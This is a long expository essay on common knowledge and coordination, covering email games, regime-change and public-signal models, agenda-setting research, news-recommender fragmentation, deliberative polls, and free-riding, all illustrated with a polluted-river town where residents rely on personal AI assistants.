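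Robert Aumann gave a mathematical definition in 1976. It starts from a list of ways the world might be, and asks which of them each person can tell apart. Suppose that assistants privately warn some residents when the river is poisoned, and never raise a false alarm. For the mother and the retired teacher there are four possible situations:

| Situation | River | Who got a warning |
|---|---|---|
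| 1 | Clean | Neither |
| 2 | Poisoned | Only the mother |
| 3 | Poisoned | Only the teacher |
| 4 | Poisoned | Both |

If both women got a warning, situation 4 is the real one, but the mother can't tell it from situation 2. In situation 2 the teacher would have had no warning, so she couldn't rule out situation 1, where the river is clean. Under Aumann's definition, something is common knowledge only if it is true in every situation that steps like these can reach. Two steps lead to a clean river, so the poison isn't common knowledge, even though both women know about it. With a siren, only situations 1 and 4 would be possible and both women could tell them apart, so no step would lead out of situation 4 and the poison would be common knowledge.

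Common knowledge is a very demanding standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that later researchers defined approximate versions for situations where the strict one seems unattainable.

### A hundred emails are not enough

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that even a long chain of confirmations can fall short of common knowledge. In a version of his game set in the river town, a laboratory gives its results only to the mother. If it found poison, her computer automatically emails the teacher's, the teacher's computer confirms, the mother's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. The two women gain if they accuse the factory together and there is poison. Either woman loses more than she could have gained if she accuses it alone or when there is no poison.

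If the teacher gets no email, she stays silent, because poison was unlikely to begin with. If the mother's computer has sent one email and received no reply, either the email got lost (a 1% chance) or it arrived and the reply got lost (a 0.99% chance). It is slightly more likely that the email got lost, in which case the teacher knows nothing and will stay silent. The mother would lose more by speaking alone than she would gain by speaking with the teacher, so she stays silent too.

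If the teacher's computer has replied once and received nothing more, her reply is slightly more likely to have been lost than the mother's next email. If her reply was lost, the mother is in the position just described and will stay silent. The teacher can work this out, so she stays silent too. The same argument works after any number of emails. Both women know about the poison, and each knows that the other knows, and so on through many levels, but neither speaks. They could have spoken if they had heard the result together.

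This is hard to believe as a prediction about people. Most people would go to the hearing after two or three confirmations, and Rubinstein calls the example paradoxical. It shows what perfectly calculating players would do when being wrong about each other would harm them badly. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to more realistic timing, and to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once, much like a town that talks in a dozen separate group chats.

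Michael Chwe's book *Rational Ritual* (2001) explains public ceremonies as a way of producing common knowledge. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) reports that part of his evidence comes from advertising. Advertisers pay more per viewer to reach large audiences, and they are more likely to do so for products with a strong social side. A new messaging app, for example, is worth having only if other people join, and someone who sees it advertised during a national cup final knows that millions of others have just seen the same advert. If the same people were shown the advert one at a time, they would learn as much about the app but much less about whether others had seen it.

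### How many people must speak at the hearing?

The email example involves only two people, far fewer than a town. Economists study larger groups with a regime-change game, which they apply to revolutions, currency crises and bank runs.

Let θ be the share of residents who must speak at the hearing before the council acts against the factory. Speaking lowers a person's payoff by t. If the share who speak reaches θ, the town wins and each speaker gets 1, for a net gain of 1 − t. Otherwise each speaker loses t. People who stay home get nothing either way. In reality they would enjoy the clean river too, so this assumption removes the free-rider problem.

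Suppose first that the value of θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1. Each person does better by speaking if they expect everyone else to speak, but only loses t by speaking if they expect nobody else to. Everyone speaking and nobody speaking are both equilibria, because in neither case could anyone do better by changing only their own choice.

Now suppose that residents have only private estimates of θ. Each person's assistant gives a figure that is a little off in a random direction, and nobody sees anyone else's figure. People speak if their estimate is below some cutoff. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, write down two conditions for a game like this one. Their version includes committed partisans who always act, and without them the solution is short:

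1. A resident whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff must be undecided. She therefore thinks that the town will win with probability t, because then her expected gain equals her cost.
2. Call the highest θ at which the town still wins θ*. At that point just enough people speak, so θ* equals the share of residents whose estimates are below the cutoff.

Because the errors are symmetric, the undecided resident's estimated probability of winning equals the share of residents who would be above the cutoff if θ were θ*. So at θ*, a share t of residents stays silent and a share 1 − t speaks, which means θ* = 1 − t.

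Suppose the burden of speaking is half as large as the benefit of winning (t = 0.5). If residents have only private estimates of θ, the town wins only when it needs fewer than half of them to speak. Suppose it needs 70% (θ = 0.7). With common knowledge of θ, everyone speaking is an equilibrium. With private estimates that are typically off by ten percentage points, about 2% of residents speak and the town loses, even though almost all residents have an estimate below 100% and so believe the town would win if everyone spoke.

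Residents stay at home because of a chain of reasoning that starts with the most pessimistic. Those whose estimates are above 100% never speak, because they think the hearing is hopeless. A resident with an estimate of 95% can't tell how it compares with her neighbours' estimates. If the estimates are very precise, the share of people with lower estimates than hers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If only those people speak, the town needs that share to be at least 95%, and the chance of this is 5%. That chance is too small to justify giving up the equivalent of half the prize, so she stays at home. Residents with slightly lower estimates can predict this and face nearly the same calculation. The reasoning continues down to an estimate of 50%, where the chance of winning is just high enough to justify speaking.

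*Public vs. Private Information* (Koeppl, 2014), a set of lecture notes, shows how quickly certainty about what other people know runs out. If estimates are never off by more than five points, a resident whose estimate is 75% can be sure that the town needs at most 80%. To be sure that all her neighbours are sure of this, she would need an estimate of 65%. Another layer of "everyone knows" would require 55%, and the ninth layer would require an estimate below zero. More accurate estimates allow more layers but never produce common knowledge.

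Private estimates can also produce action. If the town needs only 30% of its residents to speak, everyone staying silent is an equilibrium under common knowledge. But with the same private estimates as before, about 98% speak and the town wins. Angeletos and Werning state the general result in *Crises and Prices* (2006). As private estimates become exact, action becomes certain if θ is below 1 minus the cost and stops if θ is above it.

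The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much speaking harms the speaker. If that harm equaled a tenth of the prize, the town would win whenever it needed less than 90% of its residents to speak. If it equaled nine tenths, the town would win only when it needed less than 10%. In this model, private information does little damage to a petition but a lot to a public accusation against the main employer.

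### Adding a report that everyone reads

Suppose the council also publishes its own estimate of θ, which everyone reads and knows that everyone else reads. Whether this brings back the possibility of acting together depends on how accurate it is compared with the private estimates. Economists measure accuracy as precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the typical error. With normally distributed errors, Angeletos and Werning show that there can be several equilibria only if

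public precision ÷ √(private precision) > √(2π), or about 2.5.

If a public report has a precision of 10 (a typical error of about 32 percentage points) and private estimates have a precision of 4 (a typical error of 50 points), the ratio is 10 ÷ √4 = 5, so several equilibria are possible. If assistants improve and private precision rises to 25 (a typical error of 20 points), the ratio falls to 10 ÷ √25 = 2, and only one equilibrium is left. The public report is as good as before and every resident is better informed, but people rely more on their own figures, which differ, so they find it harder to predict each other.

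An example calculated with Angeletos and Werning's equation shows what the town can lose. Suppose again that speaking costs half the prize, that the town actually needs 70% of its residents to speak, and that the council's report puts the figure at 60%. With the less accurate assistants, there is one equilibrium in which the town wins as long as it needs less than about 97%, and another in which hardly anyone speaks. With the more accurate assistants, there is a single equilibrium, in which the town wins only if it needs less than about 23%. Since the town needs 70%, it can win only with the less accurate assistants.

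If the report had been wrong in the other direction and said 40%, more accurate assistants would have helped. There would have been only one equilibrium, in which the town wins whenever it needs less than about 77%, so it would have been certain to win. With the less accurate assistants, it might have won or stayed silent.

When there are several equilibria, joint action is possible but not certain, because the model doesn't determine which one people will end up in. That depends on things outside the model, such as whether a respected neighbour says she is going, or whether people in the town have turned up before. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees several equilibria only for some reports. In this example, with a ratio of 5, the council's figure must be between about 36% and 64%. If the figure is 90%, everyone stays at home.

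Once private estimates are typically off by less than about 40 points, a public report can be less accurate than they are and still keep the possibility open:

| Typical error of private estimates | Typical error the public report must stay below |
|---|---|
| 50 points | 45 points |
| 20 points | 28 points |
| 10 points | 20 points |
| 5 points | 14 points |

So a town could keep up with improving assistants even if its public information improved more slowly than they did. Hellwig, in *Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium in Co-ordination*, makes a related argument against the claim that a little private noise is enough to leave a single equilibrium. If all information gets better and people still have some valuable public information, several equilibria remain. The danger arises when private information improves while public information stays the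 same or gets worse.

### Do personalised feeds silence protest?

Ova applies this game to personalised feeds, as part of a long argument about why revolutions against capitalism have failed. Ova counts city squares, single-channel television and the Friday prayers that preceded Iran's 1979 revolution as public signals, and argues that even a million people who hold the same grievance separately are not a movement. Ova assumes that personalised feeds leave no public signal of how discontented people are, so there are only private signals and a single equilibrium.

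Ova overstates what its model implies. It claims that the whole range in which people could have coordinated "goes quiet", leaving revolt only for extreme cases. But the model's cutoff is 1 − t, and revolt becomes certain below it. When the cost is half the prize, as in the paper's diagram, people stay quiet in half of the range and revolt in the other half.

The paper raises serious objections to its own assumption. One is the finding that social media and mobile phones increased protest in Russia and Africa. Ova replies that connecting people is different from choosing what they see. Another is that people learn from failed attempts. If a hundred people speak at the hearing and the council ignores them, the whole town finds out that a hundred wasn't enough, and everyone knows that everyone found out. Ova cites later theoretical work in which such lessons bring back several equilibria and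 produce waves of attempts, without any outside public signal.

Ova also concedes that visible participation is a public signal. In Leipzig in 1989, each Monday's demonstration showed East Germans how many others were willing to march. Feeds make such participation easier to see, but they hide how many people have seen it.

The earlier result reverses in Angeletos and Werning's version of the game, where everyone gets the same imprecise view of how many people are acting. If the view is so poor that half the town could easily look like anything from 16% to 84%, private estimates that are typically off by 50 points give a ratio of 2 and one equilibrium. Estimates that are off by 20 points give a ratio of 5 and several equilibria. With the council's report, the same two ratios were the other way round. When people know more about θ, turnout depends more closely on θ, so seeing the crowd gives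 everyone better public information. The model simplifies by letting people react to a crowd as it forms, but Angeletos and Werning get similar results when some people move early and others watch them before deciding.

In theory, better private information makes coordination harder if people can't see each other and easier if they can. Ova accepts that theory can't settle which effect is larger for feeds, and uses the protests of 2019–24 in Hong Kong, Chile, Lebanon, Iraq, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh as a test. Crowds were often enormous, but by Ova's count the regime changed only in Sri Lanka and Bangladesh, where, in Ova's view, the state could no longer buy protesters off. Ova scored these cases after they had happened, so they are weak evidence for the theory. They are better evidence against its simplest version, since the protesters had personalised feeds and still filled the squares.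 Ova answers that the squares briefly restored the public signal, but this doesn't explain how the first few thousand people got there.

### What changes with assistants

The assumption that people have no public signal fits assistants better than it fits feeds, because an assistant's answer normally comes without other people's reactions, and the conversation leaves nothing for neighbours to notice. If residents get their information this way, they are closer to the version of the game in which better private advice makes coordination harder.

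Tailoring could do this without making anyone less well informed. Suppose the precision of each resident's public and private information adds up to 20. If 15 is public and 5 private, the ratio is 6.7 and the town can coordinate, but if tailoring reverses that split, the ratio falls to 1.3 and the town has a single equilibrium. Each resident's overall estimate is equally accurate in both cases, with a typical error of 22 points, so an audit that checked only the accuracy of assistants' answers would miss the change.

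Angeletos and Pavan (2005), in *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information*, separate the accuracy of people's information from its transparency, meaning the extent to which people share the same errors. They point out that a central bank can change the transparency of an announcement without adding or withholding information, by wording it so that people interpret it in the same way or in different ways. A steerable assistant could have a similar effect on somebody else's announcement. If the council publishes a single notice about the hearing, but each resident reads only a personalized summary with different parts left out, the notice will no longer work as a public signal.

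A generic assistant would work almost as well as the siren only if residents knew it was generic. The whole town would then share its mistakes, which is bad for accuracy but doesn't stop people from predicting each other.

The game also differs from the river town in what people learn privately. In the game, private signals are about θ, the number of people needed. Most of what assistants tell these households is about filters, measurements and house prices, and would leave them no better informed about θ. In the model, that would harm coordination only if residents stopped reading the public report or were no longer sure that others read it. None of this theory was written about assistants, and it can't tell us how often that happens.

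### When shared signals do harm

Since public signals are so good at moving people together, they can also move everyone in the wrong direction. Morris and Shin study this in a game where each person wants to do two things: match the true state of the world, and match what everyone else does. An investor, for example, cares what a company is really worth but also what other investors will pay for it. Let α be the precision of the public signal, β the precision of each private signal, and r, between 0 and 1, how much people care about matching each other. In equilibrium, the weight that people place on the public signal is:

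α ÷ (α + β(1 − r))

If r is 0, people weigh the two signals by their precision alone, so two equally precise signals get 50% each. The public signal's share rises to 67% if r is 0.5 and to 83% if r is 0.8. This is rational because the public signal is the better guide to what others will do. But private errors tend to cancel out across a large group, while an error in the public signal pushes everyone the same way. Morris and Shin mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because people felt that noise in the monthly figures was making financial markets too volatile.

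More accurate public information can therefore leave people worse off. Lars Svensson questioned in 2006 whether this matters in practice, according to *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007). Morris and Shin's model gives some reason to share his doubt. In the model, a small improvement in the public signal does harm only if the ratio of its precision to that of the private signals, α ÷ β, is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is never larger than 1/8. The public signal's typical error would therefore have to be more than 2.8 times as large as that of the private signals.

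In the model, publishing a public signal can be worse than publishing none. Under the same welfare formula, publishing is better only if α ÷ β is above 2r − 1. If r is 0.75, the public signal must be more than half as precise as the private ones. Very good personal assistants would make the private signals more precise, so the public signal would have to be more precise too. A council with a rough first measurement of the river might therefore do better to wait for a second one.

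That conclusion depends on an assumption that doesn't fit the river town. In Morris and Shin's game, matching other people has no value for the group, because whatever one person gains by it, others lose. The town, however, needs coordination to clean up its river. Angeletos and Pavan show that whether more precise public information helps depends on this difference. In their example of a new industry that becomes more profitable as more people invest, people coordinate too little, and more precise public information always leaves them better off, even though it makes total investment more volatile.

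Angeletos and Pavan's 2005 paper gives a more general rule for cases where people already make the best use of what they know. Giving people more of their information in common helps if each person's action makes the same action more worthwhile for others, and hurts if it makes that action less worthwhile. Speaking at a hearing is a case where it helps, since every extra speaker improves the odds for the rest. Angeletos and Pavan only study games with one equilibrium, so they don't count the value of making a better outcome possible and may understate the case for public information in the river town.

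The regime-change game also works the same way whether or not the joint action is a good idea. Replace the residents with depositors and θ with the share of them who must withdraw their money before the bank fails. Public news then makes a run possible. Angeletos and Werning note that widespread coverage of a panic may lead other depositors to empty their accounts, and that Argentines could follow the fall in bank deposits in the news throughout 2001, before their banks suspended payments. In the river town, if everybody learned at once from a siren that the water was poisoned, the couple selling their house might find that half the street had put theirs on the market too. Private warnings would make it harder for people to panic together, for the same reason that they make it harder to protest together.

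Shared signals do the most harm when people need to do different things. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 AI agents, all running on a small GPT model, choose between two identical roads every day. A road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone used it, so the best outcome was an even split, with every trip taking 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. When Ezaki and colleagues added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the message and switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the road that had been more crowded, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. An agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but hardly any did, and the jam lasted for all 100 rounds.

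The agents' similarity to one another seems to have mattered as much as their getting the same message. Twelve groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split between the roads, including the groups that got the same tip and warning. Agents running on Claude Haiku and Gemini shifted in the same direction as the GPT agents but didn't get stuck on one road. When 15 GPT agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44, because the people took the road that the agents avoided.

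Giving different agents different messages shortened trips. In groups of 20, trips took 71 minutes when all the agents saw only the previous day's travel times, and 95 when all of them got the tip and warning instead. When 5 of the 20 got the tip and warning and the rest saw the travel times, trips took 65 minutes. A town evacuating by two bridges, or buying bottled water from a handful of shops, would likewise do better if assistants didn't send everyone to the same place.

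## Can a public agenda form when each person gets separate answers?

A public agenda can still form when people get separate answers, as long as they also learn about problems from the same news, from events or from each other. Most people still do, because few rely on chatbots for news. An agenda would be harder to form if assistants replaced those sources. The river town can't organise a hearing until enough residents see the river as a problem to deal with now, and it will struggle to reach a decision if residents understand the choice in unrelated ways.

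### How news coverage influences what people worry about

In 1972, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the classic study of agenda-setting, the news media's influence on which issues people think about rather than which side they take. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what they were most concerned about, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much attention the newspapers, magazines and television news available to those voters gave to each main campaign issue. The correlation between the voters' priorities and the coverage was about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

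A sample of 100 people in one university town can't show how strong the influence is in general, and a near-perfect match is more likely when there are only a few issues. Most later comparisons found correlations of at least 0.5. Over the 1960s, coverage in American news magazines had a correlation of 0.78 with what people told the Gallup Poll was the country's most important problem.

Correlations don't show who influenced whom, since editors may follow their readers, and an event such as a war will worry both. The experiment on X's feed is better evidence of cause, because switching on the algorithm changed which issues people prioritised.

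It is less clear how strong agenda-setting is now that audiences are split among many outlets. Social media may preserve some of it, because people who avoid the news still see stories their friends share. *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country* (KU News, 2018) describes a comparison of 16 countries, which found that the effect's strength varied with people's age, education and politics, and with a country's wealth and media freedom. So a result from Chapel Hill in 1968 may not apply elsewhere.

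These correlations also can't show how concentrated an agenda is. Suppose a local paper runs four stories about the river, three about roads, two about schools and one about taxes. In one town, 40 of 100 residents name the river as their main concern, 30 name roads, 20 schools and 10 taxes. In a neighbouring town the numbers are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each of the other 90 residents names something nobody else mentions. Coverage and concern correlate perfectly across those four issues in both towns, but the neighbouring town has hardly any public agenda. If assistants gave everyone different priorities, a study like the one in Chapel Hill could miss the change.

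### Asking about the news instead of reading it

The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its annual *Digital News Report*. Social media and video networks have overtaken television news and news organisations' own sites and apps as the most widely used way to get news. Far fewer people use chatbots for news. The report's chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use at 10%, up from 7% in 2025, and only 1% of people call AI their main source. Press Gazette notes that use isn't rising in the UK or the US.

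Some groups use chatbots for news more than others. In the youngest age group, 17% of people do, compared with 5% in the oldest. The share is about 15% among people on the far left and far right. Among the heaviest news consumers it is 18%, compared with 7% among people who get news once a day. Most of these heavy consumers presumably already know what is in the headlines.

Among people who use chatbots for news, the most common use is asking a follow-up question (42%), while 35% use them to get the latest news. Only three or four people in a hundred therefore get the latest news from a chatbot in a given week. Someone who asks a follow-up question has usually heard about the story somewhere else, so that other source sets the agenda and the chatbot only explains the story.

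Some users then read the original story. About 9% of people in those 27 markets use AI chatbots for news, and 4% of everyone surveyed, including people who never use chatbots for news, say they regularly click through to sources. That means something like two in five users say they regularly click through, although people don't always report their own habits accurately. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* contrasts the "only 4 percent" who click through with the 44% who trust AI-generated news, but only the 44% is a share of users.

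Assistants could affect the public agenda more if people stopped getting news elsewhere. An assistant that only answers questions won't tell a couple selling their house about dying fish unless they ask, whereas a newspaper puts the story on the front page for all its readers.

A personal briefing could mention the fish without being asked. But if it ranks problems by the user's values, each person gets a separate front page. The mother might see school places first and the river fifth, while the retired teacher sees the river first. Both briefings could be accurate, and both readers would know about the river, but only the teacher would consider it urgent.

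### Measuring how much two agendas overlap

Suppose these are the two women's briefings:

| Rank | The mother | The retired teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | School places | River pollution |
| 2 | Road safety | Climate change |
| 3 | Childcare costs | Library closures |
| 4 | Waiting times for doctors | Pensions |
| 5 | River pollution | Building on farmland |

The simplest measure of overlap is the number of issues two lists share divided by the total number of distinct issues on them. These five-issue lists share one issue and contain nine distinct issues, so their overlap is 1/9, or 11%. If they shared two issues, it would be 2/8, or 25%, and if they shared all five, it would be 100%.

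The same calculation can be applied to the ChatGPT test in which the model listed the world's three biggest problems for conservative and liberal profiles. The overlap between the lists was 0% when the profiles were in custom instructions and roughly 100% when they were in memory. The test was too small to establish which result is typical, but the contrast shows that overlap can depend heavily on a product's design.

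This measure ignores rank, although people are more likely to notice the top of a list. Researchers who study news recommenders, the systems that choose stories for each reader, have a measure called Fragmentation that takes rank into account. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) introduced it on the reasoning that the smaller the differences between people's recommendations, "the more we can speak of a joint agenda". Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, revised the calculation:

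1. Software groups articles about the same event, so two people who read different reports on the river still count as having seen the same story.
2. Each story on a person's list gets a weight of 1 divided by its rank. The weights are then scaled to add up to 100%. In a list of five, the top story gets 43.8% and the bottom one 8.8%.
3. A standard formula for the distance between two distributions, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares two people's weights. The result is 0 if the weights are identical and 1 if the people have no stories in common.
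4. The score for a whole recommender is the average over many randomly chosen pairs of users.

When two lists have only one story in common and it has the same weight w in both, the formula reduces to √(1 − w). The overlap between the two women's lists is 11% wherever the river appears, but Fragmentation depends on its position:

| Where the river appears | Fragmentation |
|---|---|
| First on both lists | 0.75 |
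| First on one list, fifth on the other | 0.91 |
| Fifth on both lists | 0.96 |

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tried the measure on data from MSN News users in October and November 2019. Four personalised recommenders scored between 0.88 and 0.90, and a random one scored 0.94. A recommender that favoured the most popular stories scored 0.89, about the same as the personalised ones, although giving everyone the same popular stories should produce a score near 0. This is probably because each recommender could choose only from the stories MSN had originally shown a particular user on a particular visit, and those already differed. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how much personalisation divides people.

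*D-RDW* (2025) compared recommenders on another set of news data and found that some designs left users with more stories in common than others. A company that wanted its assistant's briefings to overlap could presumably measure their Fragmentation and adjust them.

Averages over pairs can still mislead. If every resident's list includes the river and four issues that nobody else has, every pair has an overlap of 11%, and the whole town has a problem in common. Three residents can have the same overlap in every pair with no problem on all three lists, if one pair shares only roads, another only schools, and the last only rents. To tell whether a town has an agenda, researchers would also need to count how many people have the same problem near the top of their lists. Even that count would measure shared knowledge rather than common knowledge, which also requires people to know what others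 know.

Whether a high Fragmentation score is bad depends on the theory of democracy used to judge it. Vrijenhoek and colleagues, comparing several theories, expect high Fragmentation from a recommender meant to support personal development and autonomy, and low Fragmentation from one meant to help people act as citizens or debate each other. Steerable assistants raise the same conflict between personal control and joint action.

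### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Even if the whole town agrees that the river comes first, residents may understand the choice so differently that voting can't settle it. Suppose the council considers three options: giving every household a water filter, making the factory treat its waste, and closing the factory. Three residents rank them like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
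|---|---|---|---|
| Factory worker | Filters | Treatment | Closure |
| Mother | Treatment | Closure | Filters |
| Teacher | Closure | Filters | Treatment |

Filters beat treatment two to one, with the votes of the worker and the teacher. Treatment beats closure with the votes of the worker and the mother, and closure beats filters with the votes of the mother and the teacher. Whatever the town chooses, a majority would prefer something else. Social scientists call this a majority cycle, and it can occur even when each person's ranking makes sense.

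A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the town votes first on filters against treatment and then puts the winner against closure, it closes the factory. If it starts with treatment against closure and then puts the winner against filters, it chooses filters.

The worker and the mother both place the options on a scale of strictness, from filters to treatment to closure. The teacher doesn't. Perhaps her assistant has presented the issue as one of trust, and she thinks the factory would cheat on treatment, so she prefers either extreme. If she also thought in terms of strictness, she would rank closure first, treatment second and filters third. Treatment would then beat each alternative by two to one, and the order of the votes wouldn't matter.

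The three residents would still have different first choices, agreeing only on how to line up the options, and each would like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Preferences that fit such a line are called single-peaked, and they rule out majority cycles. With an odd number of voters, the winner is the favourite of the person in the middle. But people who agree on a line can also overlook a valid objection. If the factory would cheat, the town needs to hear the teacher's reason before it votes for treatment.

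In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) used nine Deliberative Polls to examine whether discussion brings people closer to such a line. In these polls, a random sample of the public receives balanced briefing materials, spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questions experts. Participants ranked the options before and after. For each of 13 issues, the researchers calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. In the river example, that share is two thirds before the teacher changes her ranking and 100% afterwards.

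On average, it rose from 51% to 61%. The increase depended on how much public attention the issue had already received:

| Public attention before the event | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (such as electricity policy in Texas) | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate (goals for Texas electricity) | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| High (such as the future of the British monarchy) | 3 | 75% | 74% |

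The issues that got the most attention also had the fewest options, which makes a high share easier to reach. But the pattern held when List and colleagues adjusted for this. The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. Few people there had thought about that before, and the options were easy to order from no sharing to compulsory sharing. A new local problem like the river may be similar.

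People didn't generally come to agree on the answer. Agreement on a first choice rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. At one of the Texas events, new wind or solar plants were initially the first choice of about two thirds of those who gave one. Afterwards, energy conservation was the most popular, with just under half. Yet the share of participants whose rankings fitted one line rose from 39% to 52%.

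Participants who knew more at the end moved 15 percentage points closer to a common line, compared with 5 points for those who knew less. That suggests they weren't just copying politicians' positions. Some evidence also suggests that the discussion itself caused the shift. In New Haven, half the groups discussed tax sharing first and half discussed it second, and in both cases most or all of the shift came during the part of the event that included that discussion.

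This doesn't prove that separate answers would produce majority cycles. Several researchers argue that cycles are rare in practice, and List and colleagues say that people can come to arrange the options along the same line by thinking alone. If every assistant described the river as a trade-off between jobs and clean water, residents might order the options the same way without meeting. But participants in a Deliberative Poll get the same briefing, hear the same experts and listen to each other's reasons. Someone whose briefing is fitted to her own values might learn just as many facts without learning how her neighbours see the choice. An assistant could instead be used to help neighbours discuss the choice together.

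### Building common ground through conversation

If residents do talk to each other, they may be able to build an agenda without a newspaper or a public meeting. The simulation by Ye and colleagues shows how that could happen. It has 500 simulated people in a network of close groups with some links between them. There are several competing versions of a topic, such as different descriptions of what is wrong with the river. For each version, each person has a level of certainty that others know it, from −1 (sure they don't) to 1 (sure they do).

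At every step, one person passes a version to a neighbour in the network:

1. The sender usually picks a version that she is fairly sure others know.
2. The receiver accepts or rejects it. The more certain he is that others know it, the more likely he is to accept.
3. His response may not reach the sender. She then treats the silence as rejection, as acceptance or as something in between.
4. Both update their certainty. The sender moves a fifth of the way towards 1 after an acceptance and a fifth of the way towards −1 after a rejection. The receiver becomes more certain if he accepted, and less certain about the versions he didn't hear.

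For example, if the sender's certainty is 0.5, it rises to 0.6 after an acceptance and falls to 0.2 after a rejection. If she hears nothing and treats silence as neutral, it falls to 0.4.

Ye and colleagues model face-to-face talk as an exchange in which 10% of responses are lost and silence counts as rejection. In their model of online talk, half the responses are lost and silence counts as neutral. With two competing versions, face-to-face talk typically produced one common ground, while online talk produced about two. With 16 versions, face-to-face talk produced an average of two and online talk an average of twelve.

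They then varied the two settings separately:

- One common ground formed most reliably when many responses got lost and people treated silence as rejection. That combination quickly eliminates versions, including some that receivers had accepted.
- Several formed when people treated silence as neutral. They could also form when people treated it as rejection but nearly all responses arrived, because more versions then survived.
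- None formed when people treated silence as acceptance and had 8 or 16 versions to choose from. People kept repeating their own version because nothing told them that it hadn't caught on.

The most surprising result is that clear communication alone isn't enough to unite everyone. The contrast between online and face-to-face talk is weaker evidence, because it comes from the settings Ye and colleagues chose to represent each. Real online conversations vary, and people may well take silence in a busy group chat as agreement.

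Forming common ground was also slow. With 16 versions in the face-to-face setting, most people had still joined only a local group after starting an average of about 6,000 conversations each. The simulation's steps don't correspond to days or weeks, but a town with a hearing next month might not be able to wait for an agenda to form this way. A single public announcement could establish one much faster.

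The simulation contains no assistants, so extending it to them is guesswork. If assistants gave residents many different descriptions of the river problem, that might resemble adding more versions, which made splits more likely. If people asked their assistants instead of their neighbours, a common version would have fewer conversations in which to spread. But an assistant might equally tell everyone the same version, and the simulation can't show which effect would be larger.

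### Who chose the old agendas?

The shared agendas of the past also had serious faults. A small number of editors and broadcasters chose what millions of people saw, and they left out many problems. An older essay from the US-based Social Science Research Council describes activists turning to the mass media to mobilise support and relying less on grassroots organisations. Its examples include the Native Americans who protested at Wounded Knee and antiwar demonstrators. Groups that journalists ignored found it much harder to get their problem onto the agenda.

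List and colleagues point out that the issues that get public attention need not be the important ones, so a shared agenda can also be about the wrong things. If the factory owned the river town's only newspaper and kept news of the dead fish out of it, every reader would have the same list of stories. Fragmentation would be 0, but the river wouldn't be on the agenda.

A resident whose child has an unexplained rash could ask an assistant about it and learn of a possible link to the water without waiting for an editor to take an interest. But if ten families learn this separately, they still need a way to find each other and tell everyone else. If people in the town read only personal briefings, there is no front page where the families can do that.

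## Will people still contribute and organise when each has a loyal assistant?

A loyal assistant would tell a selfish person not to contribute. Its advice to anyone else would depend on how much they care about other people and what they expect those people to do. Contributions can also fall without anyone deciding to contribute less, because people who get answers privately may stop asking questions in public, and people who solve a problem for themselves may stop pressing for a solution that helps everyone. Programmers have largely stopped posting questions on the best-known public site, partly because of AI, but people seeking other kinds of advice on Reddit hadn't stopped six months after ChatGPT's release. No one yet knows whether assistants make people less likely to join or organise anything.

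### What a loyal assistant would advise

The economist Mancur Olson set out the free-rider problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that each member of a large group gets back such a small share of what they contribute that they are better off leaving the work to others. Many scholars at the time assumed that people with a common interest would act on it.

Suppose 100 residents of the river town have 10 units of money each and can pay into a clean-up fund. Each unit in the fund produces five units of benefit, which all the residents share equally. Someone who pays in one unit therefore gets back 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05. But if everyone pays in everything, the fund of 1,000 produces 5,000, and each resident ends up with 50 instead of 10. The table shows what one resident ends up with:

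| | Nobody else gives | 50 others give everything | All 99 others give everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps her 10 units | 10 | 35 | 59.5 |
| She gives her 10 units | 0.5 | 25.5 | 50 |

Giving leaves her 9.5 units worse off whatever the others do. If she cares only about her own money, a loyal assistant should tell her not to give. If all 100 residents are like her and follow the same advice, each ends up with 10 units, even though no assistant has made a mistake.

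A resident who cares about her neighbours should get different advice. Each unit she gives costs her 0.95 after she gets her share back, and brings the other 99 residents 4.95 in total. Giving is worth it to her if she values a neighbour's unit at more than 0.95 ÷ 4.95, or about 19%, of one of her own. To advise her well, her assistant has to know how much she cares about her neighbours. If it has inferred her values from questions about shopping, it may assume that she cares only about her own money.

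Some people will give only if enough of their neighbours do, so an assistant needs to forecast how many will give before it can advise them. Suppose a resident of a town of 100 is willing to give as long as half the town does. Her assistant should say yes if it expects 60 others to give and no if it expects 40. An assistant that sees only her conversations has little basis for that forecast, but it wouldn't need one if she could pledge to give only if half the town does.

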